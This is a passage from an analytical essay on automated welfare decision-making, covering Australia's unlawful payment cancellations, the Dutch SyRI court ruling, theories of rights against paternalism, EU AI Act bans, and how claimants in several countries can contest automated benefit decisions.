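Each of these decisions looks small to the person who makes it. A provider's employee who records a missed appointment adds one demerit, and the official who handles the eighth failure asks only whether Dean had a reasonable excuse for that one. Under the original rules, nobody at that last stage had to ask whether losing another month's income was a fair response to everything that had happened.

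### Suspensions and employment

DEWR says the framework aims financial penalties only at people who persistently miss their tasks, but payment suspensions affect many more people. ACOSS (2025), the umbrella body for Australian welfare organisations, counted 1 million suspensions over the previous year. The Antipoverty Centre, in *Second damning report in two weeks exposes government’s wilful negligence*, calculated from official data that more than 280,000 people had a payment suspended in the first quarter of 2025, over a third of everyone with requirements, in a quarter when computer problems temporarily stopped penalties. Kelly (2025), in *Centrelink threatening payment suspensions at rate of five a minute*, reported 2,683,605 "suspension actions" between June 2024 and July 2025, but this figure seems to include notices that only threatened a suspension.

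No evaluation appears to have measured whether the framework gets people into work. Evidence on similar schemes is moderately favourable. The Institute for Employment Studies' *Work-first interventions* found that programmes combining help with sanctions often raise employment and shorten unemployment, though few good evaluations exist. It also found that frequent personal contact with an adviser contributes greatly to success, and recommended moving away from models that rely mainly on compliance. Combined programmes may therefore work largely because of the help they provide.

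Leaving benefits is a poor measure of success. According to *Profit over people*, a critical essay from Power to Persuade, the government pays providers for moving people off benefits, whether those people find a job or lose their payment as a penalty. If so, a cancelled payment can count as a good result even when it leaves the job seeker poorer.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman adds that the number of jobs limits what pressure on job seekers can achieve. Unemployment was 4.1 per cent, below the roughly 4.5 per cent that Australia's central bank considers sustainable without rising inflation, so many people would probably stay out of work however hard they looked for a job. Supporters of the framework could reply that better job searching lowers the sustainable rate. If so, the benefit should show up in an evaluation.

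### Is the framework paternalistic?

Dworkin defines paternalism as interference with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, that is motivated only by concern for that person's good.

When Dean has little else to live on, his freedom to refuse the state's money and the conditions attached to it is a weak reason to deny that the framework interferes with him. The Ombudsman notes that even the full payment leaves people below the poverty line.

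Dean would lose his payment if he refused to agree to a Job Plan. His agreement looks like consent, but agreement under this kind of pressure is weak evidence of what a person wants. *An Australian's Struggle for Support in a System Primed to Punish* (O'Donovan, 2026) describes a real claimant, Mr R, who waited over a month for the government to grant his benefit, then lost it two days later for failing to enter into a Job Plan on time. A tribunal decided his case almost a year after that.

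The framework doesn't meet the condition about motive, because its aims are mixed. DEWR wants claimants to take responsibility for themselves and find work, which may be good for them. But claimants also owe these efforts in return for public money, as a matter of fairness to taxpayers, and each person who leaves the system reduces its cost. The framework as a whole is therefore not paternalistic by Dworkin's definition, though parts of it may be. One test is whether officials would keep a requirement if it did the claimant no good. They would probably still make Dean accept a suitable job, since that saves money. A compulsory course that never leads to a job would be much harder to justify to taxpayers.

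Mixed aims also make it hard to show that the framework has failed. A minister can defend it as fair to taxpayers if it doesn't raise employment, or as a way to get claimants into work if it treats them unfairly.

### Mead's defence of supervised welfare

The American political scientist Lawrence Mead made the best-known case for supervising people on welfare, in *Beyond Entitlement* (1986) and in *The New Paternalism* (1997), which he edited. He argued that most poor adults without jobs already want to work and believe that they should, but that many don't act on this because they are discouraged or their lives are disorganised. In his view, a requirement with consequences gives them a reason to stop putting it off, which money alone or optional training does not. Le Grand would call this paternalism about means, because it serves an aim the claimant already has.

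Mead also thought that work requirements treat poor people as equals. Other citizens have to earn their living and obey rules, and a state that expects nothing from claimants implies that they can't do the same. This part of his case doesn't depend on whether supervision makes anyone better off.

Claimants' groups reject his account of why people miss their tasks. ACOSS's *Damaging compliance system must stop immediately after damning Ombudsman report* says the framework "assumes people have done something wrong". In an earlier ACOSS survey, 66 per cent of respondents said their payment had stopped because of a provider's mistake. Respondents may have had worse experiences than most claimants, but a provider's mistake has nothing to do with a claimant's willpower. ACOSS also counted nine people on unemployment payments for every entry-level job available at the time.

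In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) joined ACOSS and three other organisations in calling for an end to all compulsory activities. The groups argue that penalties make work harder to find. They say that losing a payment means going without food or missing the rent, and sets back people who are trying to deal with other problems.

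The evidence on similar schemes doesn't support the claim that requirements never help, and Mead's argument about willpower probably does describe some claimants. But the programmes he admired depended on staff who knew their clients, checked on them often and followed up when they disappeared. Dean's supervisors don't know that he can hardly read. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) shows that this problem is common. Between July and September 2024, 61 per cent of Services Australia's findings that someone couldn't meet the requirements were due to newly disclosed information. The result often depended on how well claimants could speak up for themselves to an official they had never met. Officials can't tell from a demerit whether someone needs a push or different tasks, so Mead's argument supports close supervision much better than it supports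 this framework.

### From "must" to "may"

Until April 2022, the official at the last stage had to impose the penalty if Dean had persistently missed his tasks and the official didn't accept his excuse. Parliament then changed the word "must" in the law to "may". The official now had to consider Dean's circumstances and decide whether cancelling his payment was the right response, even if Dean had no reasonable excuse. The government gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

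The software did not allow for this decision, because it cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that a claimant had no reasonable excuse. The officials didn't consider the claimant's circumstances either, so the mistake was in their procedures as well as in the code. DEWR told the Ombudsman that it had planned no changes to existing practice because it had understood the amendments as bringing the law closer to that practice.

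In this way 964 people lost their payments between April 2022 and July 2024. DEWR later reviewed all their cases, intending to compensate only those who would have kept their payments if officials had used the discretion properly. According to the Ombudsman, it had recommended compensation for 651 of them by December 2025. The step officials skipped would therefore probably have changed the outcome in about two thirds of cases.

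Sparks and Jayaram argue that fixed rules protect people from the whims of officials, but the framework removed only some discretion. Providers could still decide whether to accept Dean's reason for missing an appointment, and the Ombudsman found that a high proportion of their decisions were not upheld on review. Dean was therefore still exposed to a caseworker's bad judgment, but an official could no longer choose to be lenient.

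### The Ombudsman's findings

In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were unlawful. When DEWR's policy staff and lawyers drafted the amendment together, the policy staff had apparently made assumptions about how much the lawyers knew about the software. Neither DEWR's nor Services Australia's quality checks detected the error. A separate review by the consulting firm Deloitte found the system so unstable that the firm could not vouch for its decisions.

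Wong and Mitchell report in *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled* that DEWR learned of the problem in September 2023 but took ten months to pause the cancellations. Another 45 people automatically lost their payments after the pause.

The 2022 Act contained a broader safeguard that might have exposed the error sooner. The Act required DEWR's secretary, the department's most senior official, to issue a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on natural justice, human rights, transparency, bias, privacy and accessibility. More than three years later the secretary still hadn't issued it.

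Robodebt was partly responsible for the delay to the Digital Protections Framework. This earlier scheme used averaged income data to demand repayment of welfare debts that many people did not owe. A royal commission reported in July 2023 that removing "the human element" had been a key factor in the harm. After this warning about automation, DEWR's secretary put off the framework to keep it consistent with new government-wide rules on automated decisions. The Ombudsman replied, convincingly, that the secretary could have issued the framework and revised it later.

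In December 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman published the second report, which showed who had lost their payments. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected, but on average only 16 per cent of people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. The Ombudsman suggested that stigma against unemployed people might help explain why DEWR supervised providers so weakly.

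By then 604 people had received $872,963.80 in total, an average of about $1,445. The Ombudsman considered the process unfair because people who had lost more than their benefit had to make a separate claim and find evidence of events up to three years earlier. The cancellations were unlawful even for people who would have lost the payment anyway. Republican theorists would add that each of the 964 was subject to arbitrary power, including those a careful official would also have penalised.

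The penalty could still frighten people after DEWR paused it. In February 2025, about six months into the pause, Services Australia was still warning claimants by letter that they could lose their payment if they missed another task. Recipients had as much reason to comply as before, although nobody could carry out the threat during the pause.

### Promises and the return of penalties

DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), it promised that human decision-makers would consider each person's circumstances, such as domestic violence or a risk of homelessness, before any decision to reduce or cancel a payment over missed tasks. It also promised compensation for people harmed by unlawful cancellations. The Point (2026) reported that the government had set aside A$44 million, mostly for the human decision-makers.

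The penalties are now coming back in stages. On 26 October 2026 DEWR resumed suspending payments to people who refuse suitable work and cancelling payments to those who don't get back in touch within four weeks of a suspension. It began inviting people to claim compensation the same month. The Digital Protections Framework was still a draft at the time. Staff guidance from Services Australia confirms that ordinary suspensions for missed tasks had continued throughout. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan (2026), now DEWR's secretary, says the penalties for persistent failure, which affected the 964, should return in the first quarter of 2027 but will stay paused until the human decision-makers are in place.

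This order is hard to defend. The Antipoverty Centre says officials and software cancelled more than 80,000 payments in a single year before the pause, under the rules that were about to return. One of its partners, Economic Justice Australia, estimates that about 310,000 people have lost payments illegally. If this campaign group's estimate is even roughly right, the 964 are a tiny fraction of the people affected. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) says in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* that the resumed cancellations can still happen without human oversight. Duggan had promised better guidance for decision-makers, software changes and additional safeguards before cancellations resumed, but human involvement only in "key parts" of the process and discretion only "where required by law".

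Responsibility has also been difficult to assign. When a journalist asked the employment minister about the framework, she called its legality "a matter for the secretary". Arena's *Social Coercion After Robodebt* (2026) criticises her larger reform of employment services, announced in May 2026, for keeping both mutual obligations and private providers.

### Putting discretion back

Adding a person won't restore the discretion if that person can only confirm what the software proposes. The simplest test is to give the system an invented case like Dean's, in which the claimant has no reasonable excuse but cancellation would plainly be wrong. If an official can't record that result and leave the payment running, the discretion exists only in the statute. DEWR could have run this test on the day the law changed, and could repeat it after every software update.

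The official also needs to know about Dean's reading and have time to ask about it. Whether the official knows depends on the provider's records, which the Ombudsman found minimal and generic in the cases it observed. An official with ten minutes and an empty file will probably make the same decision as the software.

DEWR could check for this by publishing how often officials find no reasonable excuse but decide not to cancel. Its compensation review suggests that about two thirds of the 964 should have kept their payments, which gives a rough comparison. New cases may differ, and reviewers know more than the official who made the original decision. But if officials spare only one or two people in a hundred, they are probably not using their discretion.

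## The Dutch ruling against SyRI, and rights as limits on optimisation

In February 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication"), which linked government records to flag people for benefit-fraud checks. By stopping the entire system, the court did more than an official can do by using discretion to spare one claimant.

The state used SyRI to protect public money, not to improve the lives of the people it flagged, so the system was not paternalistic. The ruling is still relevant to paternalism because the court agreed that the state was pursuing a good aim and stopped the system anyway. A right that can limit how the state fights fraud might also limit how it promotes health or savings.

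### How SyRI flagged people

The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how a project worked:

1. At least two public bodies, such as a city council and the tax office, asked the minister of social affairs to run SyRI on their records.
2. A processing agency combined the records and replaced names, addresses and identity numbers with codes.
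3. Software compared the records with a risk model. It gave points for each sign of possible fraud, with more points for less common signs, and marked every case that reached a cut-off.
4. The agency restored the identities in the marked cases. Analysts at the labour inspectorate then decided which ones deserved investigation.
5. The minister sent the public bodies a risk report on each person selected, and could keep it for up to two years.

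The law allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data, including people's work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, debts and benefits. The court found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside these categories. The state revealed only a few of the indicators used to flag possible fraud, such as renting several lock-up garages and registering several vehicles within a short time.

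A risk report was not a finding of fraud, and officials could not penalise anyone based on it alone. The court still held that such a report had a significant effect on a person's private life, partly because police and prosecutors could ask for it.

### The court's reasoning

Several civil rights groups, joined by the trade union FNV, argued that SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Article 8 allows a state to interfere with private life if the interference has a basis in law, serves one of the aims it lists and is "necessary in a democratic society". To meet the last condition, the state must strike a fair balance between the public interest and the individual's right.

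The court accepted the state's aim, agreeing that welfare fraud was a pressing problem and that the state should use new technology against it. Fraud undermines the public support on which social security depends, and the state put the amount at between half a billion and one billion euros. The court did not require proof that SyRI worked, although the claimants said its projects had achieved nothing.

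The state lost on fair balance, largely because of secrecy. It refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection. It told the court that SyRI used a simple decision tree and did not learn from data, but the court could not check this. The state did not individually notify people whose records went into SyRI, and those with a risk report learned of it only if they asked or if an investigation followed. The court could not see how they could defend themselves against the report.

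Secrecy also made SyRI's use in poor districts harder to defend. The state confirmed that it had used the system only in what it called problem districts. The claimants argued that looking for fraud mainly in these districts uncovers more of it there, which then seems to confirm the districts' bad reputation. The American Society of International Law notes that the United Nations poverty expert Philip Alston had warned the court of threats to the human rights of "the poorest in society". The court found a risk that the model would link fraud to low income or an immigrant background, and no way to verify that the state had dealt with this risk. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated, or that choosing poor districts was always wrong.

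The remaining problem was that no independent reviewer examined each project as a whole before it began. Each public body decided whether its own data were necessary, and the committee that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

The Hague District Court therefore ruled that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect. It left in place a broader provision letting the same public bodies exchange data to fight fraud, and it did not order the state to publish the model. Since the faults were secrecy and missing safeguards, a more open system with an independent check might pass the same test.

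### After SyRI

The state did not appeal, and no single system replaced SyRI. A broader data-sharing law, the Data Processing by Partnerships Act, took effect on 1 March 2025. It covers four existing partnerships that deal with organised crime, money laundering and criminal assets, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), so it is not a direct successor. The Dutch technology magazine Computable reports that FNV opposed the law and that critics call it the "Big Brother law". It also reports that, unlike the SyRI law, the act requires the partnerships to notify people when exchanging their data, with exceptions.

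The law that once contained SyRI may also be put to a more welcome use. Staatscourant's *Advies Raad van State* (2025) concerns a bill to amend it so that benefit agencies and municipalities can offer people services proactively. Records that reveal overclaiming can presumably also help identify people who claim less than they are entitled to.

Because the state did not appeal, no higher Dutch court reviewed the reasoning. A district court's judgment does not bind other courts, so its influence on them depends on whether judges find it persuasive. The European Commission cites the ruling in its guidelines on banned uses of AI, beside an example that resembles the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud.

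### Three accounts of how a right limits a goal

Suppose a health agency links hospital records to supermarket payments. Vera has diabetes, so once she has bought her weekly limit of sugary food, the till blocks her from buying more. The agency estimates that the scheme will prevent 300 amputations a year. Unlike SyRI, the scheme is clearly paternalistic, because it overrides Vera's choices for her own good.

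In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick treats rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal and are not part of the goal itself. A planner therefore may not violate Vera's right even to prevent two violations of rights elsewhere. On his view, the agency may not stop Vera from spending her own money at a willing shop, whether this would prevent 300 amputations or 3,000. It could block her purchases if she asked it to, because people can waive their rights. Nozick left open whether a constraint may be violated to prevent a catastrophe.

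Nozick's list of rights is hard to combine with any welfare state, since he compared taxes on earnings to forced labour. The objection that protects Vera's shopping would also rule out the public hospital that treats her. But someone who rejects his list can still treat a few rights, such as medical confidentiality, as side constraints.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who defined paternalism) described rights as trumps. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he argued that if someone has a right, the state may not override it just because the public would be somewhat better off. He allowed exceptions to protect another person's right, to prevent a catastrophe or, for less fundamental rights, to secure a clear and major public benefit.

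Dworkin denied that people have a general right to liberty. When a city makes a street one-way, it reduces drivers' freedom but violates nobody's rights. He based rights on the state's duty to treat everyone with equal concern and respect. He thought one purpose of rights as trumps was to prevent outcomes from being decided by a majority's preferences about how other people should live, such as Prude's preference about Lewd's reading. On this view, a limit on sugar for all shoppers might not violate any right, but a limit imposed only on people with diabetes, because voters consider them irresponsible, would fail to respect them as equals. Using Vera's medical records without her consent probably violates a right too, whatever voters think of her.

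The Hague court used a third approach, proportionality, which is common in European courts. A judge normally asks four questions:

1. Does the measure have a legitimate aim? Vera's health qualifies, since Article 8 lists the protection of health.
2. Does the measure help to achieve it? This is doubtful if Vera can pay in cash or send a friend.
3. Would a milder measure work about as well? A limit that patients choose for themselves might.
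4. Is the benefit worth the interference? The judge weighs the amputations prevented against the use of medical records and the embarrassment of a refusal at the till.

The German legal theorist Robert Alexy describes constitutional rights as "optimisation requirements", which the state must fulfil as far as other rights and goals permit. On his account, proportionality is a kind of optimisation, and the right is one of the things the judge tries to maximise. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that rights lose their priority if judges weigh them like any other good. Alexy's defenders can point to the necessity test, under which even a very large benefit doesn't justify a measure if a milder one would achieve it.

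| | Side constraint | Trump | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could justify overriding Vera's right? | Nothing, except perhaps a catastrophe | Another person's right, a catastrophe or sometimes a major public benefit | A large enough benefit that no milder measure would achieve |
| The scheme as planned | Forbidden | Probably forbidden, because of the medical records | Probably fails, because a voluntary limit is milder |
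| Better software prevents 900 amputations | Still forbidden | Probably still forbidden | Might pass, if a voluntary limit prevents far fewer |

The last row matters most for a system that keeps improving. Proportionality protects rights less as the welfare gain grows, as does a weight on liberty in a planner's objective. Trumps weaken less, and side constraints least, but both protect only the rights on the list.

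Proportionality can be stricter in practice than this suggests. The Hague court never had to decide how many euros of recovered benefits would justify a given loss of privacy. The state had withheld the information needed for that comparison, and the court counted this against it. An agency that wants judges to weigh the advantages of its system therefore has to show them how it works.

### Can proportionality catch accumulation?

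A proportionality review can cover the combined intrusion of all the data uses within a single project. In the SyRI case, each public body assessed only its own files, and the court rejected the state's argument that these checks together amounted to a full review. A tax record, a housing record and a list of debts may each reveal little, but when an agency links them they can show whom Vera lives with and how close she is to losing her home. Somebody has to assess the linked records, because most of the intrusion comes from combining them.

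When restrictions accumulate across separate laws, their combined effect is much harder to catch, because a court rules only on the measure the claimants challenge. A court that rules on the tenth restriction on Vera's diet need not ask whether anyone should have to live under all ten, so it can miss the overall effect in the same way as the official who checks only one of Ruth's 200 defaults.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has gone further than most in considering the combined effect of surveillance measures. In 2005 it upheld the satellite tracking of a suspect whom police were also watching in other ways. But it warned that measures acceptable on their own can be unacceptable together, and it told investigators to coordinate them. In 2010, in a case about stored telephone and internet records, it said that legislators considering new duties to store data must take account of all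 existing collections.

Other courts could adopt this approach by asking what a measure adds to those already in force and whether the total is still acceptable. They would need a reliable list of existing measures, which governments rarely keep. If the total is too high, they would also have to decide what to strike down, since the newest measure may be the most useful. A legislature is better placed to make that choice because it can repeal the least useful measure. Proportionality review can therefore catch accumulation only if someone has a duty to examine the total, since a judge who looks at each measure separately will usually miss it.

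### Fixed prohibitions in the EU's AI Act

A legislature can also ban a practice in advance, so that officials can't argue for it case by case. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act contains a list of such bans. Three of them concern the steering and scoring of people. As Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text, nobody may sell or use an AI system that:

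- uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made;
- exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, in order to distort their behaviour or with that effect;
- scores people over a period of time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to their behaviour, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.

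The bans on manipulation and exploitation apply only if the system causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act does not apply to systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, or to those developed and used solely for scientific research.

The requirement of harm leaves wide room for paternalism. In its guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission imagines a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to make people stop smoking. It concludes that the ban does not cover this chatbot, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and "outweighed by the long-term benefits for users' health". The ban looks fixed, but this conclusion rests on a judgment about proportionality. The same guidelines give the protection of autonomy as a reason for the ban, yet someone who stops smoking because of messages she can't perceive has not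 decided to stop. The guidelines are not binding, and other laws may still protect her, but the guidelines suggest that a health agency could manipulate people as long as it made them healthier.

Under the guidelines, authorities should consider the cumulative effects of several actions when judging how serious a harm is. Many small manipulations could therefore fall under the ban together if they harm people, though merely reducing people's control over their own lives would not be enough.

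The ban on social scoring comes closer to SyRI. It covers companies as well as public bodies and does not require significant harm. According to the Commission, even an extra inspection can count as bad treatment. A welfare agency may use lawfully collected data that are relevant to the benefit, but it may not estimate the risk of fraud from a claimant's behaviour on social media or her spouse's nationality if these have no apparent connection to fraud. In another of the Commission's examples, a city may not withdraw benefits from residents because they volunteer too little or return library books late.

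The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that scoring borrowers, insurance customers or suspected fraudsters for a specific purpose remains legal if it follows other laws and leads to proportionate treatment. Under the ban, authorities must therefore still judge which data are relevant and which treatment is proportionate. The Commission puts the burden of showing relevance and proportionality on whoever supplies or uses the system, who must explain how it works and where its data come from. A state that kept its model secret, as the Netherlands did with SyRI, would struggle to meet this requirement.

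The ban might still not have covered SyRI. The Act covers only systems that infer from the data they receive how to produce their results, so it may not cover software that follows rules written entirely by people. If SyRI was a simple decision tree of that kind, the ban would not have applied, whereas Article 8 applied however simple the software was. It is also hard to say whether the ban would cover Vera's scheme. The agency would say that it uses health data for a health purpose, but she could reply that a hospital and a supermarket are unrelated settings. If the same score also affected her chance of public housing, the ban would almost certainly apply.

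### Enforcement up to December 2026

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 (German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, *Prohibited practices*). Member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce them. By March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries (Marcelin, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office and the national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

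Secure Privacy (2026), a company that sells compliance software, reports that nobody had publicly announced any enforcement under Article 5 by the middle of that year. The Commission first used its new investigatory powers on 29 August, but according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked developers of general-purpose models about safety, copyright and training data, not about manipulation or social scoring.

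The newest bans took effect on 2 December 2026 and cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) adds that individuals can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. A company that breaks any of the Article 5 bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined, so the agencies that run welfare systems may not face the largest penalties.

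Under the EU's AI Act, software that decides who is entitled to benefits can be legal but "high-risk", which brings duties such as human oversight and risk management. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a law passed in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). Until then, a benefit system that the Act doesn't ban has to comply with older laws, including Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, but not with the Act's main rules for high-risk software.

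### Do rigid limits cost too much?

A fixed limit will sometimes prevent something good. A law banning every use of medical records at supermarket tills would stop the agency from refusing to sell Vera cake, but it would also stop a till from warning a customer with a severe nut allergy about a new recipe. Followers of Conly would add that some people do lose their feet because the state respected their choices, and that many of them would have wanted help.

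An exception for consent would allow the allergy warning and let Vera sign up for a limit on sugar. People who refuse and later regret it would still be worse off. Defenders of fixed limits can accept this loss because officials make mistakes, the same reason utilitarians gave against case-by-case powers. Here, the agencies that want exceptions would also estimate their benefits. This argument is strongest for practices that are rarely beneficial and easy to abuse, such as scoring people on their whole lives. It is weak for linking records, which can do a great deal of good or harm depending on the safeguards.

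The cost of stopping SyRI may have been small, since it was only the money SyRI would have recovered beyond what ordinary checks could find. The billion euros that the Dutch state mentioned was an estimate of fraud, not of what SyRI would have recovered. SyRI had run only five projects since the law authorising it took effect, and the court had no evidence before it that they had saved much.

Another objection is that judges know little about statistics or public budgets and should leave such systems to experts. The Hague court largely accepted this for budgets. It gave the state some latitude, accepted its figures and declined to judge whether stricter checks on new applications would have made SyRI unnecessary. It decided the case on questions judges handle every day, such as whether a party has supported its claims and whether a person can answer an accusation. If the state published a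 complex model, the next case would be harder because judges would have to understand the model, but they can appoint experts, as they do in medical cases.

Some critics care less about whether judges know enough than about whether they have the right to overrule an elected parliament. This is a serious concern where a judgment permanently removes a choice from voters. The SyRI judgment left most of the choice with them, because the Dutch parliament can still pass a law that allows records to be linked to find fraud, provided the law lets someone outside the government check how the system selects people.

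## Contesting automated benefit decisions in the Netherlands, Spain, South Africa and Britain

The independent check that the Hague court wanted would protect everyone whose records go into a system. Someone whose own case goes wrong also needs contestability, a practical way to challenge the decision and have it changed. Most benefit systems offer some kind of appeal, but it may be useless to the people who need it.

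### What contesting requires

Suppose a city stops Amina's housing benefit because its software has confused her with a well-paid woman of the same name. To get the benefit back, she needs five things:

1. Notice: the city tells her that it has stopped the benefit and how she can object.
2. Reasons: it tells her that the cause was a salary, so she knows what to dispute.
3. Access to evidence: she can see the salary record and submit proof that it isn't hers.
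4. A reviewer with power to change the result: someone other than the original decision-maker considers her proof and can restore the payment.
5. Relief in time: the money arrives before she loses her flat.

If one of these five parts of the appeal system is missing, the others may not help a claimant. A fair hearing, for example, is little help if it takes two years and she has already been evicted. If each part works for 90 per cent of claimants, and the failures are independent, all five work for only 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. An agency that checks each part separately could therefore greatly overestimate how well the whole system works.

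### Rights in European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions, as a benefits law might, must include its own suitable safeguards.

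Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it seems an agency could avoid it by having an official approve whatever the software proposes. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that welfare officials nearly always follow.

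In February 2025 the court ruled on the right to an explanation. A phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of how the check had used her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a formula would not. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

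The AI Act adds two provisions for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, guard against relying on them too much, and override them. Article 86 entitles a person to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects her, even if an official made the final decision. It doesn't entitle her to a new decision. For benefit systems, Article 14 has been postponed to December 2027. Article 86 probably has little force before then, because it depends on the same classification of systems as high-risk.

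In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 already goes further, allowing most such decisions provided that people receive information about them and can comment, contest them and get a human to intervene.

All these rights depend on how much the agency relied on software or what kind it used. In the four national cases, other laws and institutions mattered more.

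### The Netherlands: reviewers who thought they had no choice

The Dutch government pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and settles the amount at the end of the year. *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal* (Blokker, 2026) explains that the tax authority recovered money on an "all-or-nothing" basis. Where it suspected fraud, it reclaimed the allowance for the whole year, and a clerical error could cost a family tens of thousands of euros. A machine-learning model, separate from SyRI, helped choose which parents to audit. Its indicators included a foreign background and the distance between home and nursery. The scandal involved more than 35,000 parents.

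In a hypothetical example, a mother's childcare costs €10,000 a year. She receives an allowance of €8,000 and should pay the other €2,000 herself, but pays only €1,500. A proportionate correction would reduce her allowance to 80 per cent of the €9,500 paid, or €7,600. She would then repay €400, instead of the full €8,000 required under the all-or-nothing approach.

Blokker reports that parents often received no proper reasons and no hearing. When parents went to court, the country's highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, for years agreed with the tax authority that the law required full repayment. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount, which meant that judges could have helped these parents all along. The court later admitted that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

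Better rights against the algorithm would therefore have solved only part of the problem. The model affected who was audited, but the mother with a €500 shortfall would have lost her appeal even if an official had picked her file at random. The strict judges had a respectable motive, since courts are supposed to apply the law even when it seems harsh. But a top court's mistake spreads through the lower courts much as a software error does through an agency's cases. Parents needed someone to notice that thousands were losing in the same way, which no judge could see from a single file. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021.

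### Spain: the code behind a refusal

BOSCO is a Spanish government program that decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity. According to *Comentario de la Sentencia del Tribunal Supremo 1119/2025*, it checks whether applicants meet the conditions for a "vulnerable" or "severely vulnerable" consumer. Civio, a non-profit that investigates public institutions, asked for the program's source code, and the government refused.

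On 11 September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ruled for Civio, concluding that the government should supply the code (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025). The judges weighed the legal limits on access to public information and treated this access as a constitutional right that people can enforce against public bodies. Digital Freedom Fund's *Hidden automated decisions for social services* adds that the ruling rejects blanket exemptions for national security and intellectual property.

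Source code matters here because the conditions for the discount are already public. If BOSCO refuses a family that meets them, either the program has the wrong facts or its code doesn't match the law. An expert with the code can find such a mismatch and help everybody it affects. An individual applicant usually needs a plain reason for her refusal, for example that BOSCO recorded two children instead of three. The Spanish ruling on source code therefore complements the Austrian credit case on explaining individual decisions.

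The objections to releasing code have some merit. Attackers could look for weaknesses that expose applicants' data, and people could learn how to avoid a fraud check. The second risk is small for a program like BOSCO, because anyone who learns the conditions and meets them is entitled to the discount, but it would be greater for a system like SyRI.

Winning the case took seven years, during which a family that BOSCO wrongly refused at the start would have gone without the discount. Civio's *Management Report 2025* says the organisation still didn't have the code at the end of that year. Civio has since been using the judgment to prepare requests to other administrations that refuse to comply. Its priorities include social security and public employment.

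### South Africa: appeals without new evidence

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to adults with very little income. About 8 million people receive it (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). Under the disputed rules, people must apply online, and software compares their details with government databases and checks their bank accounts. Anyone with an income above R624 a month is ineligible.

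In January 2025 a South African judge found both the database check and the bank check unfair. The High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) records that the parties accepted that the databases were unreliable, because people stayed on them after their circumstances had changed. The bank check treated every deposit as income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) points out that a deposit might be a temporary loan or money received on someone else's behalf.

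Suppose Thandi's brother sends her R700 to buy medicine for their mother. The bank check counts it as income, so the agency rejects her application. She appeals, but the rules don't allow new evidence, so she can't submit her brother's message or the pharmacy receipt. The reviewer sees the same deposit and reaches the same result. The government conceded in court that appeals worked this way.

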